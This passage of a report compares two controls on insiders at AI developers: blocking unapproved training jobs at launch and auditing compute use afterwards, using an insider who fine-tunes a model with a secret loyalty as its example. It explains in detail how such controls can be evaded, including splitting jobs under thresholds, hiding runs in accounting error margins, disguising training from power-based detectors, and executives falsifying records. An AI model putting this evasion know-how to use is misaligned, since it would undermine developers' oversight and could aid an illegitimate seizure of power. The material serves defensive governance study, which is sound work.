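# Blocking AI training runs at launch or auditing compute afterwards: two controls on insiders at AI developers

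## What the two controls are and what they are meant to stop

Advanced AI developers train and run their models on very large collections of specialised chips, and many of their employees can start jobs on those chips. Research depends on that access, but it also gives insiders the means to train or alter a model for private ends, which could include a bid for political power. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the developer's systems, from a junior researcher to the chief executive. Two controls address this danger. Launch-time blocking refuses to start a computing job unless it meets an approval rule. Compute accounting records what every chip did and afterwards checks the record against approved work. A company can adopt either or both.

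Suppose a researcher wants her company's best model to favour her own interests. Without approval, she submits a job that would train the model further on examples she wrote herself.

Under launch-time blocking, the software that assigns machines refuses any training job that lacks an approval. The job never runs, the model is unchanged, and the attempt is logged. An insider with an honest reason for the job has to ask for approval and wait.

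Under compute accounting, the job starts like any other. It runs on 64 chips for 40 hours and writes an altered copy of the model to storage on Sunday. Some days later, a reviewer compares the week's records with the list of approved projects, finds 2,560 chip-hours that match none of them, and asks her to explain. By then the altered copy has existed for most of a week, and the harm depends on what she has done with it.

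The example slightly favors blocking because her job has no approval. If she had held an approval for a different experiment, a simple check at launch might have let the job through. The later audit, which compares actual work with approved work, would then have been more likely to find it.

### Jobs, chips and scale

A cluster is a set of machines wired together so that thousands of chips can work on one task. A job is a program that someone wants to run on the cluster, along with its data and a request for a number of chips. The scheduler is the software that decides which jobs run on which machines, and when. Companies measure chip use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip, from any manufacturer, used for one hour.

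A training job produces model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, and stores them as files. Anyone who can read the files and has enough chips can run the model, so stopping a job after it has saved its weights does not prevent the model from being used.

Training jobs vary widely in size. Pre-training builds a model from scratch on a huge body of text and other data, and at the frontier it occupies a large part of a cluster for weeks or months. A run on 20,000 chips for 60 days would use 28.8 million GPU-hours. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, and can be as small as the researcher's weekend job. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The compute it uses varies the most of the three, because the model may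 need anywhere from a few thousand attempts to many millions.

Altering a model therefore takes far less compute than building one, and uses a tiny share of a large developer's total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a yardstick) and Anthropic probably had more than 1 million. Running around the clock, 1.7 million H100s supply about 41 million GPU-hours a day. The researcher's 2,560 GPU-hours would be roughly 1/16,000 of that.

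An insider's forbidden fine-tuning run would not stand out for being small, because many legitimate jobs are small too. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of research computing expenses at all three companies it examined. Much of the remaining spending goes on experiments, including failed jobs, debugging and idle time.

### From submission to use

AI agents as well as people can submit jobs. By August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures reported by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). When an agent submits a job, either control has to trace it back to whoever started the agent.

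Launch-time blocking acts after a training run is submitted and before it starts. It might require dual authorization, meaning that two authorized people must approve the run. Most companies would also want an emergency override, which engineers call "break-glass", to start a run without normal approval while recording the act and triggering a review.

Once the scheduler has assigned chips, the job runs and compute accounting starts collecting records of it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what such records could contain. It proposes a database to let outsiders verify that AI companies have slowed their research, but the same database would work here too. It covers all the GPU-hours a company uses. For each research job, it lists the owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets, with a pointer to the agent that started the job if there was one. The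 paper's made-up sample entries range from a customer request that took less than one GPU-hour to a research job that took 96,000.

Compute use is recorded during the job and checked later through reconciliation, which means comparing independent records of the same use and explaining every difference. Developers may have easy access to a second set of records. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that, as of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. Those companies have their own reasons to measure what their customers use.

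Outsiders cannot easily tell how detailed a record developers now keep of such use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic as planning and assessing its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Yet IT之家 reported that Anthropic was able to tally how it had used its compute over one week in July 2026. Catching the researcher would take more than a tally by broad purpose, because each job would have to be matched to an approval.

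Training programs usually save the weights at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of progress. An altered model can therefore exist well before the training job ends. Running the model from those saved weights, which engineers call inference, is a separate job and so goes through the same two controls.

Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking-related abilities, available inside the company for at least six weeks before announcing it. An approval required only at release would come too late to stop an insider who needs only internal access to the model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking that people still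 understand research done by machines, puts separate approval gates at large-scale training, internal use and external deployment. The first gate would miss the researcher's job because it is much too small to count as large-scale training.

### Preventive, detective, corrective

In auditors' terms, blocking a training run at launch is a preventive control, and auditing compute afterwards is a detective control. *Federal Internal Control Standards* (the "Green Book"), which the US Government Accountability Office revised in 2025, defines a preventive control as one that acts before the forbidden event can happen, and a detective control as one that finds the event during or after its occurrence so that someone can correct it. The correction can deal with the event itself, for instance by stopping the run and deleting the altered weights, or it can fix the weakness in the process that allowed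 the event. How well a detective control works depends on how promptly someone makes the correction.

Launch-time blocking is a preventive control, and compute accounting is a detective one. A monitor that stops an unapproved job ten minutes after it starts could be classed as either, depending on which event it is meant to stop. Its designers could fairly call it preventive, since the researcher may never get her finished model and the monitor may well prevent the use of an altered model. But if the aim is to keep unapproved jobs off the company's chips, the monitor is detective, because it detects a job that is already running and triggers a correction.

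The second reading is more useful because it ties the label to a moment that a company can observe. It also accounts for the ten minutes, during which 1,000 chips use about 167 GPU-hours. That can be enough to finish a small fine-tuning job. So the monitor is a detective control with a short detection latency. Detection latency is the time from the start of a forbidden run to the moment someone able to act knows of it.

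A control that detects a training run seconds after it starts still counts as auditing afterwards. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the electric current feeding a GPU and fitted a statistical model to the pattern of permitted work, which in that experiment meant idling and inference. The resulting monitor caught all 188 episodes in which prohibited training alternated with permitted inference, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, which is about as close to launch as detection can get. The monitor would help on machines that a company reserves for serving customers. But it only separates training from other activity, so on a research cluster, where training is routine, it would not distinguish approved runs from unapproved ones.

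GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first because, it says, they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. Where prevention is not feasible, it advises them to strengthen and speed up detection. This advice was developed for payments and benefits, where an agency knows in advance what a proper payment looks like. Researchers often do not know even a few days ahead what they will need to run, so the same ranking may not fully apply to their compute jobs.

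Anthropic already runs both kinds of control on its AI agents, though not on its staff. One monitor checks an agent's action before the agent carries it out, and in August 2026 it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews what agents have already done. IT之家 reported that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checking, and that about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A developer can therefore operate both kinds of control at great volume, but these figures are little evidence of how well either would work against a person who knows the company's systems and has a reason to hide.

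### The power grab

The harm at issue is an insider power grab, meaning an attempt by one or more insiders to use a developer's models or computers to take control of a state illegitimately. This definition draws on *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), which is concerned with a small group, or even one person, using AI to "seize control of a sovereign state". The paper also covers heads of state and generals, but the definition here includes them only if they work through someone at the developer.

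Three features of advanced AI raise the risk, in their account:

- Institutions could replace their human staff with AI systems that are loyal to the institution's leaders, who would then no longer need the cooperation of people able to refuse an order.
- A model could carry a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, trained into it, to advance one person's or group's interests.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as weapons design, hacking or political strategy, that nobody else could match.

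They wrote in April 2025 that all of this depends on AI much more advanced than the systems of that time. Their appendix mentions sign-off by several people and later review of logs as possible safeguards for AI research.

The researcher's Friday job is a crude attempt at a secret loyalty, which always requires training of some kind. Exclusive access can also involve training, since it might rely on a model without guardrails (the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests), and making one can take a fine-tuning run. But an executive might also gain exclusive access without any training, by reserving an existing model and the chips to run it for a small group.

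Executives pose a second difficulty, because a chief executive may be able to order someone to switch off a control that a junior researcher would have to get past. GAO calls this management override. It recommends dividing authority, custody and record-keeping so that no one person holds all three, but concedes that this cannot absolutely prevent override, because two or more people may collude. Dual authorization cannot absolutely prevent it either, nor can a reconciliation whose reviewers all report to the person under review.

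### Five tests

Three of the five tests for comparing the two controls are speed, error and friction. Speed is how soon the control acts. For compute accounting, that is the time it takes to detect a forbidden run plus the time someone then needs to intervene. Error includes both false positives, which are legitimate jobs that the control refuses or flags, and forbidden runs that it misses. Friction is the waiting, paperwork and abandoned experiments that the control causes for researchers who have done nothing wrong.

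Both controls can deter insiders from attempting an unauthorized run, since a launch check would block it and a later audit could expose them to punishment. GAO notes that controls that make detection and prosecution more likely can discourage potential offenders. Auditing might therefore prevent some attempts before any job runs, provided insiders believe it would catch them.

The last test is whether the control prevents harm. To do so, it must take effect before the point of no return, after which stopping the run or deleting the model no longer prevents the harm. For the researcher, that point might come when she copies the altered weights somewhere the company cannot reach, or when colleagues start using the altered model to train its successor. A control that finds her run in three days passes if she needed a month to reach that point, but not if she needed only a weekend.

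## Refusing unapproved jobs at launch

Blocking jobs at launch avoids the race between the researcher and her auditors, but the company has to decide on each job when it knows least about it.

### From request to refusal

On Friday the researcher asks the scheduler for 64 chips for 40 hours. Her request also specifies the program to run, the training examples, the model to start from and where to store the result. Before assigning any machines, the scheduler passes the request to a launch check, software that compares it with the company's approval rule. If the request satisfies the rule, the job starts. Otherwise the scheduler discards the job, sends her the reason and logs the attempt.

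The company can confirm some of these facts before the job starts, but for others it has little more than her word:

| Fact | What the company can confirm at launch |
|---|---|
| Who is asking | The account, though not always the person using it |
| Number of chips | All of it, because the scheduler hands them out |
| Duration | Nothing yet, but the scheduler can stop the job at the declared limit |
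| Code | Which stored version will run, if the company requires one |
| Training data | Which files the job will read, but not what a model will learn from them |
| Starting weights | Which model, if the weights sit in controlled storage |
| Purpose | Nothing |

A colleague who opened her data file might well notice that the examples favour her. But reading it could take hours, and launch decisions often have to happen within milliseconds, according to *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in a book by Google engineers. So someone has to read the code and data beforehand and file an approval, and at launch the software only checks that the job matches it. The protection depends on how specific the approval is. Her job would get through under an approval for "fine-tuning experiments, spring", but not under one that names a version of the code, a set of files and a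 starting model.

Spradlin and colleagues want a refusal message to explain what went wrong and how to fix it. They had seen an early Google system that could tell users only that none of 497,129 records met the policy. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the same book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn that too much detail lets a malicious user work out the policy and craft a request around it. While a system is new, they would give refused users a reference code to take to the security team. A reference code seems the better choice for jobs that involve a developer's strongest models, although it makes more work for the security team.

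The log entry has to contain enough information for a later reviewer to repeat the decision. At Google this meant joining three logs, because a job request referred to software packages and reserved machines without describing them.

### Permission or prohibition

A company can either refuse every job that lacks an approval or allow every job that is not on a list of forbidden ones. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder whose design principles engineers still use, recommends the first approach because its mistakes are easier to notice. A mistake in a system that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have got in, and that person soon complains, whereas a mistake in a system that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice.

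Suppose the company forbids anyone outside one team to fine-tune its newest model, but the rule's author forgot about last year's model, which is nearly as capable. A researcher on another team can then train the older model freely. If the company had instead required approval for all training, a similar oversight would have blocked a legitimate experiment, and its owner would have reported the problem within hours.

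The drawback is that any unplanned experiment could be blocked as a false positive. A company will be tempted to exempt jobs below some size, so small jobs, quite possibly including the insider's, would again run without approval.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that mechanisms that watch a program step by step, and stop it when the next step would break a rule, can enforce only rules whose violation occurs at a definite moment. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, meaning that some "bad thing" never happens.

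The proof depends on three requirements. In what follows, σ denotes one run of a program, seen as a sequence of steps, and OK(σ) denotes the judgement that the run is acceptable.

1. The monitor can judge each run by itself. A program obeys the rule exactly when OK(σ) holds for every run σ it could produce.
2. Nothing later can redeem a violation. If an opening stretch τ is not OK, then no run that begins with τ is OK, because the program might stop right there.
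3. A violation shows after finitely many steps. If σ is not OK, then for some number i the first i steps of σ are already not OK.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file, and if it has, the monitor stops the program when it next tries to send a message. By contrast, the rule "everyone who asks for a machine eventually gets one" breaks the third requirement, because no matter how long someone has waited, they might still get one.

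The rule "No job above 2,000 GPU-hours without approval" is enforceable. The researcher's job needs 2,560 GPU-hours, so the launch check refuses it. If she declares 30 hours instead of 40, the total falls to 1,920 and the job starts, but the scheduler can stop it after 30 hours. The job then stays within the limit, although she keeps any weights it has saved. Basin et al. (2012) classify history-based access rules, which depend on past events, as enforceable. A company could therefore also cap how much compute one person uses in a month without approval, which would help against jobs split into small pieces.

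Nothing in the launch request shows whether a job would break the rule "No job that trains a secret loyalty". Watching the job run adds little, because each training step adjusts the weights in much the same way as in an honest fine-tuning run. Treating the violation as occurring when the job saves the altered weights would formally satisfy Schneider's three requirements, but the monitor would then need a test that can detect a loyalty from the weights, and a loyalty is a fact about how the model would behave in situations where nobody has yet tested it.

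Watching the finished model one answer at a time is also difficult, because an answer that favours the researcher may be perfectly reasonable and may look suspicious only beside the answer the model would have given about somebody else. The first requirement rules out comparing runs in this way. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives an example with a similar structure. It shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce the rule that a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file did not exist.

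The same paper corrects the earlier result by showing that Schneider's three requirements are necessary but not sufficient, since some rules that meet them still cannot be enforced. It also covers checks made entirely before a program runs, as a launch check is. Such checks can enforce exactly the rules that some procedure can always decide in finite time. A mechanism may fail because it lacks the computing power to reach the answer, or because it cannot observe the relevant events. A launch check given only the request would miss a secret loyalty for the second reason, and a more sophisticated program given the same request would do no better.

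A company can still enforce a stricter rule that covers the case. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of the rule "the program eventually stops", which no advance check can decide for every program. A check can decide "the program stops within 100 steps", but this rule also rejects harmless programs that take longer. Schneider points out that the approach has a limit, since a rule can be so strict that it forbids everything.

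Requiring approval for training is a stricter rule of this kind. The launch check cannot tell which run would give a model a secret loyalty, so it blocks all unapproved training, and the company relies on its approvers to let legitimate jobs through. The rule therefore stops a secret loyalty only if an approver would recognise it in the code and data.

### Google's launch check

Google has for years checked jobs at launch on Borg, its cluster scheduler, using a system called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). In its first paper on BAB, Google (2019) described it as a way to protect user data from insiders, including outsiders who had taken over an employee's account, rather than as a control on AI training. Borg launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). That volume is comparable to anything an AI developer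 would face.

The check relies on work done before the job reaches Borg. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in 2024, at least one engineer other than the author reviews most code. A locked-down system then turns the code into a runnable program and signs a certificate listing the sources and settings used. Any later change to the program invalidates the signature.

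Each service has its own policy, and changing the policy itself requires review. By default a policy makes three demands:

- Google can trace the program back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code comes from the official repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed it.
- The configuration, including the options that an engineer would otherwise type in at launch, has gone through the same process.

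When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller queries BAB before issuing the credentials the job needs to reach other services. A job that does not meet the policy does not start, even if the person submitting it is authorized to run jobs for that service.

Besides this enforcing mode, the system has a second mode, continuous verification, which checks at least once a day on jobs that have already started and notifies the service's owners when one no longer meets its policy. *How to Ensure Software Provenance. Just like Google* (Long, 2021), a software vendor's account of the system, also lists an audit mode at launch. Spradlin and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a dry run, in which every job starts and monitoring shows which ones the rule would have stopped. In this report's terms, a dry run is a detective control, even though it checks jobs at launch.

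Google moved its teams over gradually. It first asked a handful of service owners who saw an immediate benefit to volunteer, and used their feedback before making anything mandatory. It then set up a change-management team and named an accountable owner in each product group. Lees and Chuvakin add that Google began with dry runs, which exposed existing problems without disturbing production, but found that its operations staff were spending their time on repairs instead of prevention. New projects now typically start with enforcement, after a brief dry run to check the rules. Google still advises organisations new to the method to begin with a dry run.

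BAB is the best-known example of launch-time blocking, but it is weakest as evidence about jobs like the researcher's, which are iterative machine-learning work. Google says that a few kinds of work, including the iterative development of machine-learning code, do not suit human review before launch. It uses other controls there, which the paper does not describe. Google explains in a companion document that BAB can slow the early development of new systems and experiments that use no sensitive data, so some jobs must always run without it. Google runs these jobs on separate machines to keep them away from its sensitive services. That protects the services well enough, but it would not stop an insider whose aim is the training itself.

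### The emergency override

Any launch check will eventually refuse something urgent, or break down and refuse everything. BAB has an emergency override for both situations. An engineer sets a flag on the job and writes a justification, and the job starts without meeting the policy. BAB logs the details with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

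The override lets a job run without approval and leaves reviewers to detect misuse afterwards, so its value depends on what happens after the notification. Spradlin and colleagues want every use to raise an alarm and get a quick audit, and they want uses to be rare because reviewers who see too many cannot tell malicious ones from routine ones. Barrett and colleagues would generally restrict the override to the engineers responsible for keeping the system running, who should also test it regularly. Google usually gives the review to the person's own team, since a teammate can spot a well-disguised action, such as repeated emergency access to something the person does not need. Barrett and colleagues admit that without a culture of careful auditing, reviewers approve uses without scrutiny and people use the override routinely for convenience.

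For its most security-critical services, Google requires another person's approval even in an emergency, unless normal access has failed and someone has to get back in.

AI developers could probably make the override for training narrower than Google's. An outage in a service that customers use may require new code within minutes, but few emergencies require training a model that nobody has approved. The usual urgent case would be a large approved run that has crashed, and restarting it needs no new approval.

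### What blocking depends on

A launch check protects a machine only if people cannot use the machine without passing the check. Saltzer and Schroeder call this requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. People can also reach a machine through direct login or physical access, and Google controls both separately from BAB. An AI developer may also have several clusters, chips rented from different cloud companies, and machines set aside for serving customers. If the check doesn't cover one of these, an unapproved job can run there without appearing in the scheduler's records, so the records show no violation. Controlling access to the stored weights still gives some protection, since an insider cannot fine-tune a model whose weights she cannot read.

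The declaration also has to be true. Spradlin and colleagues call this principle "Verify Artifacts, Not Just People", meaning that the company should check what will run as well as who is asking, since an authorised person may be mistaken or malicious. Signed certificates like Google's do this for code. Training data is harder to check, because two files of the same size and format can have quite different effects on a model. A company can record exactly which files an approver saw and refuse the job if they have changed. If it has only a written description of the data, a false description gets a forbidden job through with a valid approval. That may be worse than no approval if later reviewers take it as proof that someone examined the data.

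Approvers must be able to judge requests and free to refuse them. An engineer may feel unable to refuse a suspicious request from a manager or from "someone standing over their desk", as Barrett and colleagues put it. They suggest letting approvers refer a case to a security team afterwards, or auditing a share of approvals independently. Neither remedy helps much if the security team answers to the executive who made the request. The people who maintain the check need the same independence, because anyone who can change its rules can bypass approval. Collusion remains possible even then, and Maheshwari and colleagues report that leading developers acknowledge they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

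Finally, the cluster should refuse new jobs when the check breaks down. Engineers often let requests through when a decision service is unavailable, and Spradlin and colleagues say this is often necessary to keep a service running, especially when a company first introduces enforcement. The case for this is weaker on a training cluster. Jobs that are already running can continue during an outage, so the outage mostly delays new ones, and a few hours' delay to an experiment rarely harms a customer. If the company lets jobs through anyway, it has no preventive control during the outage, and someone has to review every job that started then.

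## Accounting for compute after it has been used

A company that lets jobs start unchecked, whether by policy or during an outage, has to find the forbidden ones in its records. Compute accounting treats those records as a ledger that must balance:

total chip capacity = approved use + idle time + unexplained remainder

Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours every 14 days. The company subtracts idle hours and the hours it can match to approved work, and someone then has to explain the remainder. The researcher's unapproved weekend job would leave 2,560 GPU-hours to explain.

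A remainder of zero does not rule out a hidden job, because an error in any other term can hide one. If the company forgets to count a rented cluster, the ledger omits every job run on it. If someone charges a private job to an approved project, approved use is overstated. If the records list working chips as idle, idle time is overstated. The ledger still balances in all three cases. Similarly, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says an auditor has to check both that the compute in view went where the company claims and that the company has no other compute out of view.

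### Dean and Larsen's scheme

The database that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 is the first step of a longer procedure. Every entry gives the chip type, the time window and the GPU-hours. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Other fields in the ledger |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started in turn |
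| Serving customers | Account, model, amount of text, whether the data feeds into training, and a transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep one |
| Internal use of models | The same, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, the work under watch, and a transcript on the same terms |

The most useful fields for catching insiders are probably the links between jobs, which let a reviewer trace a suspicious training run back through the agent that launched it to a person.

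The company then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the work into "capabilities" research, which helps make AI more capable, and everything else. AI classifiers do part of the sorting and people do the rest. Dean and Larsen say they have no precise definition of the boundary. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines it keeps switched on, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle.

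Every two weeks or so, the company would publish this breakdown with its method, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies that its outside auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects other than capabilities research, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. The auditor would verify the whole disclosure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal, would give such auditors about as much access as a privileged employee. That would make them insiders too, so a company would need records of what its auditors do.

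Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat. They think that with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed scheme and is not based on a trial. They published quickly and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

They also warn that a disclosure could be false because executives are lying, or because of "internal conspiracies the leadership doesn't know about". They expect disclosure to give some protection, since a chief executive and board who have to stand behind the numbers will want to be sure of them and may order more internal checks. Those checks could well catch a junior researcher, but they are much less reassuring if the chief executive is the one misusing the chips.

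### What a 6% error can hide

For the company with 100,000 chips, a 6% error over two weeks is about 2 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, excluding earlier experiments. The error would cover nearly three quarters of that training, and V3 was among the strongest open-weight models at the time.

If an insider had fit a run of that size into a single two-week period, it would have taken 8.3% of the company's capacity, which is more than the 6% error. But DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for a little under two months. That is about 2% of the chips in the larger cluster, so a run at the same pace could stay within the error in every disclosure. Totals can therefore reveal a large diversion only if it is also fast.

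This kind of accounting cannot detect a small run. A fine-tuning run on 64 chips for 8 hours uses 512 GPU-hours, or 0.0015% of the two-week capacity, and nearly 4,000 such runs would fit within the margin of error. Runs of this size are realistic. DeepSeek reported that once V3 had been pre-trained and its working memory extended, the rest of its training, including the fine-tuning that made it a usable assistant, took about 5,000 GPU-hours. An error in the estimate of idle time could by itself hide a run like that. If 7% of the cluster is idle and the company misjudges that amount by one hundredth, its estimate is off by 23,500 GPU-hours.

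A more precise audit of the same kind would not help much, because the 6% concerns shares of compute by category. If an insider trained a model to be loyal to her, a classifier would correctly count the job as research and development, and the published shares could still be exactly correct.

The random sample of projects has only a small chance of finding the researcher. It excludes capabilities research, but it could include her 2,560 GPU-hours if she had registered them as a separate safety project. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, non-capabilities research gets 4% of compute, which here is 1.34 million GPU-hours. Thirty draws weighted by size would pick her project about one time in eighteen, and readers would then see a description that she might have written herself. This doesn't count against the scheme as a way to check whether a company has slowed down, which is its purpose.

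### Matching every job

A developer that wants to catch small runs has to reconcile its records job by job. The reviewer, or more realistically a program, starts from the chips and identifies which job held each one in each hour. It then looks for an approval that covers each job and compares what the job did with what the approval allowed. The comparison uses records that different systems keep for other purposes: the scheduler's list of jobs, the storage system's log of files, and the cloud company's bill if the developer rents the chips.

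The researcher's weekend job would appear in both the scheduler's list and the storage log but would match no approval. Its size makes no difference, because each run has its own line in the ledger, whether it used 512 GPU-hours or 96,000.

If she had charged the job to a colleague's approved project, the hours would balance and only the last comparison could expose her. The reviewer would have to notice that the job read a data file that the project had no reason to use. As with a check at launch, the reviewer could not do this if the project was approved only as "fine-tuning experiments, spring". But the reviewer has evidence that is unavailable at launch. The reviewer knows how long the job actually ran, has a log of every file it touched, and can test the finished model, although such a test may well miss a secret loyalty.

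The reviewer can also check that the training happened as the record describes. Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper about enforcing rules on very large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a full record of the training, including the data and settings, and an inspector would repeat parts of it to see whether they lead from one set of weights to the next. If someone had secretly added examples to the data, the repeated steps would produce different weights.

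Shavit's inspectors would examine only a sample of chips, which works much better for large runs than for small ones. Suppose they pick 200 chips at random from 100,000, and a forbidden run leaves a fingerprint on every chip it uses. They would have a 98% chance of finding at least one chip from a run that used 2,048 chips, but only a 12% chance for a run that used 64. A company auditing itself can avoid this problem by matching all its job records automatically. It would probably repeat training only for jobs that involved its strongest models, because repeating it takes significant compute.

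### Measuring the chips from outside

All of this assumes that the records are true. Outside inspectors cannot assume that, because the company or country under inspection writes the records, so researchers have looked for evidence that does not depend on them. Baker and colleagues (2025) described six layers of verification for international agreements on AI, one of which uses monitoring already built into the chips. Several studies in 2026 then tested whether power use and other physical signals reveal what chips are doing.

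The simplest signal is total energy, and it turns out to be a poor one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from an equation much like the ledger:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

Here E is the energy a meter records, C₁ is the number of declared operations and C₂ the number of hidden ones. Each declared operation uses energy r₁, each hidden operation uses r₂, and E₀ covers overheads such as cooling. The inspector sees only E. Because the energy used per operation varies a good deal, a reading that declared work alone could explain might also include hidden work that used little energy per operation.

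From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they calculated the most hidden work that a meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. It falls as low as 0.059 if the inspector can re-run the declared work and other restrictions apply. For 100,000 chips over two weeks, that is again about 2 million GPU-hours. The 0.059 figure is close to Dean and Larsen's 6%, but the two don't confirm each other because Dean and Larsen's figure concerns shares by category rather than a limit on hidden work.

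The pattern of power use over time reveals more than the total. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). In tests on simulated power readings, with 200 five-minute traces for each condition, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

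The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector caught 87% of runs disguised this way. In a small-scale experiment, training with that disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, and training with another form of disguise needed 267% more.

These are good results for an inspector who wants to know whether a data centre that claims to be serving customers is secretly training a large model, but they don't help detect the researcher's job. In the simulation, one dominant job takes 90% of the computing power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The researcher's job would be one of these eight small runs, which are also present when the dominant job is legitimate, so the detector's threshold already allows for them.

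Sensors closer to the chip can detect smaller jobs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, memory use and power, and sampled them once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work, which would mean many false alarms to investigate on a busy cluster. Against the hardest disguises, which were not in its training data, its detection rate fell to between 43% and 87%.

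Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, preferred a sensor that the chip's operator could not control. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

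They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. For each of the four kinds of disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the others. It caught three kinds at least 99% of the time and the fourth in 48% to 88% of cases. An extra rule aimed at the fourth kind raised that to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. An insider could often accept that, since a 69% cut would turn an eight-hour job into one of about 26 hours.

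Unlike these classifiers, Kimpson's supply-current monitor flags anything that departs from permitted work. In principle this suits a company with a list of approved jobs, because the monitor can flag an undeclared job whether or not it is training. But it needs a recording of every permitted kind of work, made over several days. When Kimpson used short recordings from one day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A research cluster runs new experiments all the time, so the monitor would raise alarms almost constantly.

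### When the suspect keeps the records

These methods were designed for outside inspectors, who mostly want to know whether a chip is training at all. A developer's own auditors need to know whether anyone approved the training, which they cannot determine directly from power readings.

Auditors mostly don't need sensors to check on a junior researcher, because they can learn far more from ordinary logs than from a probe on a power cable. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who rents chips from an operator who runs the whole machine, and she is more like the customer. She controls her own program but not the scheduler, the storage log or the underlying software. She can mislabel her job, but she cannot easily remove it from records that other people keep.

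The head of infrastructure is more like the operator, and so is a chief executive who can give that person orders. Either may be able to change the scheduler's list, and the chips' own readings would be no safer. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even high-end chips such as the H100 have no built-in sealed logs, and anyone with privileged control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold for such an operator only if new hardware protects the readings. Kimpson's monitor is also vulnerable, because if forbidden training runs while someone is recording the permitted work, the monitor can learn to accept that training and will then fail to flag it.

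To catch such a person, reconciliation needs at least one record that they cannot alter. For rented chips, the obvious choice is the cloud company's bill. For the developer's own chips, it could be a power meter that belongs to someone else. A meter is most useful for checking the idle line in the ledger, because chips recorded as idle should not be drawing as much power as busy ones. It would have to be close to the chips, because the researcher's 64 chips are 0.064% of the cluster and their power use would be too small to notice in a reading for the whole site.

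Bills and meters cannot reveal a false approval. If an executive has the job entered as an approved project, with accurate hours and a plausible name, all the compute records will agree with one another. Only someone who knows what the project was supposed to be, and who does not answer to the executive, is likely to object.

### How earlier misuse came to light

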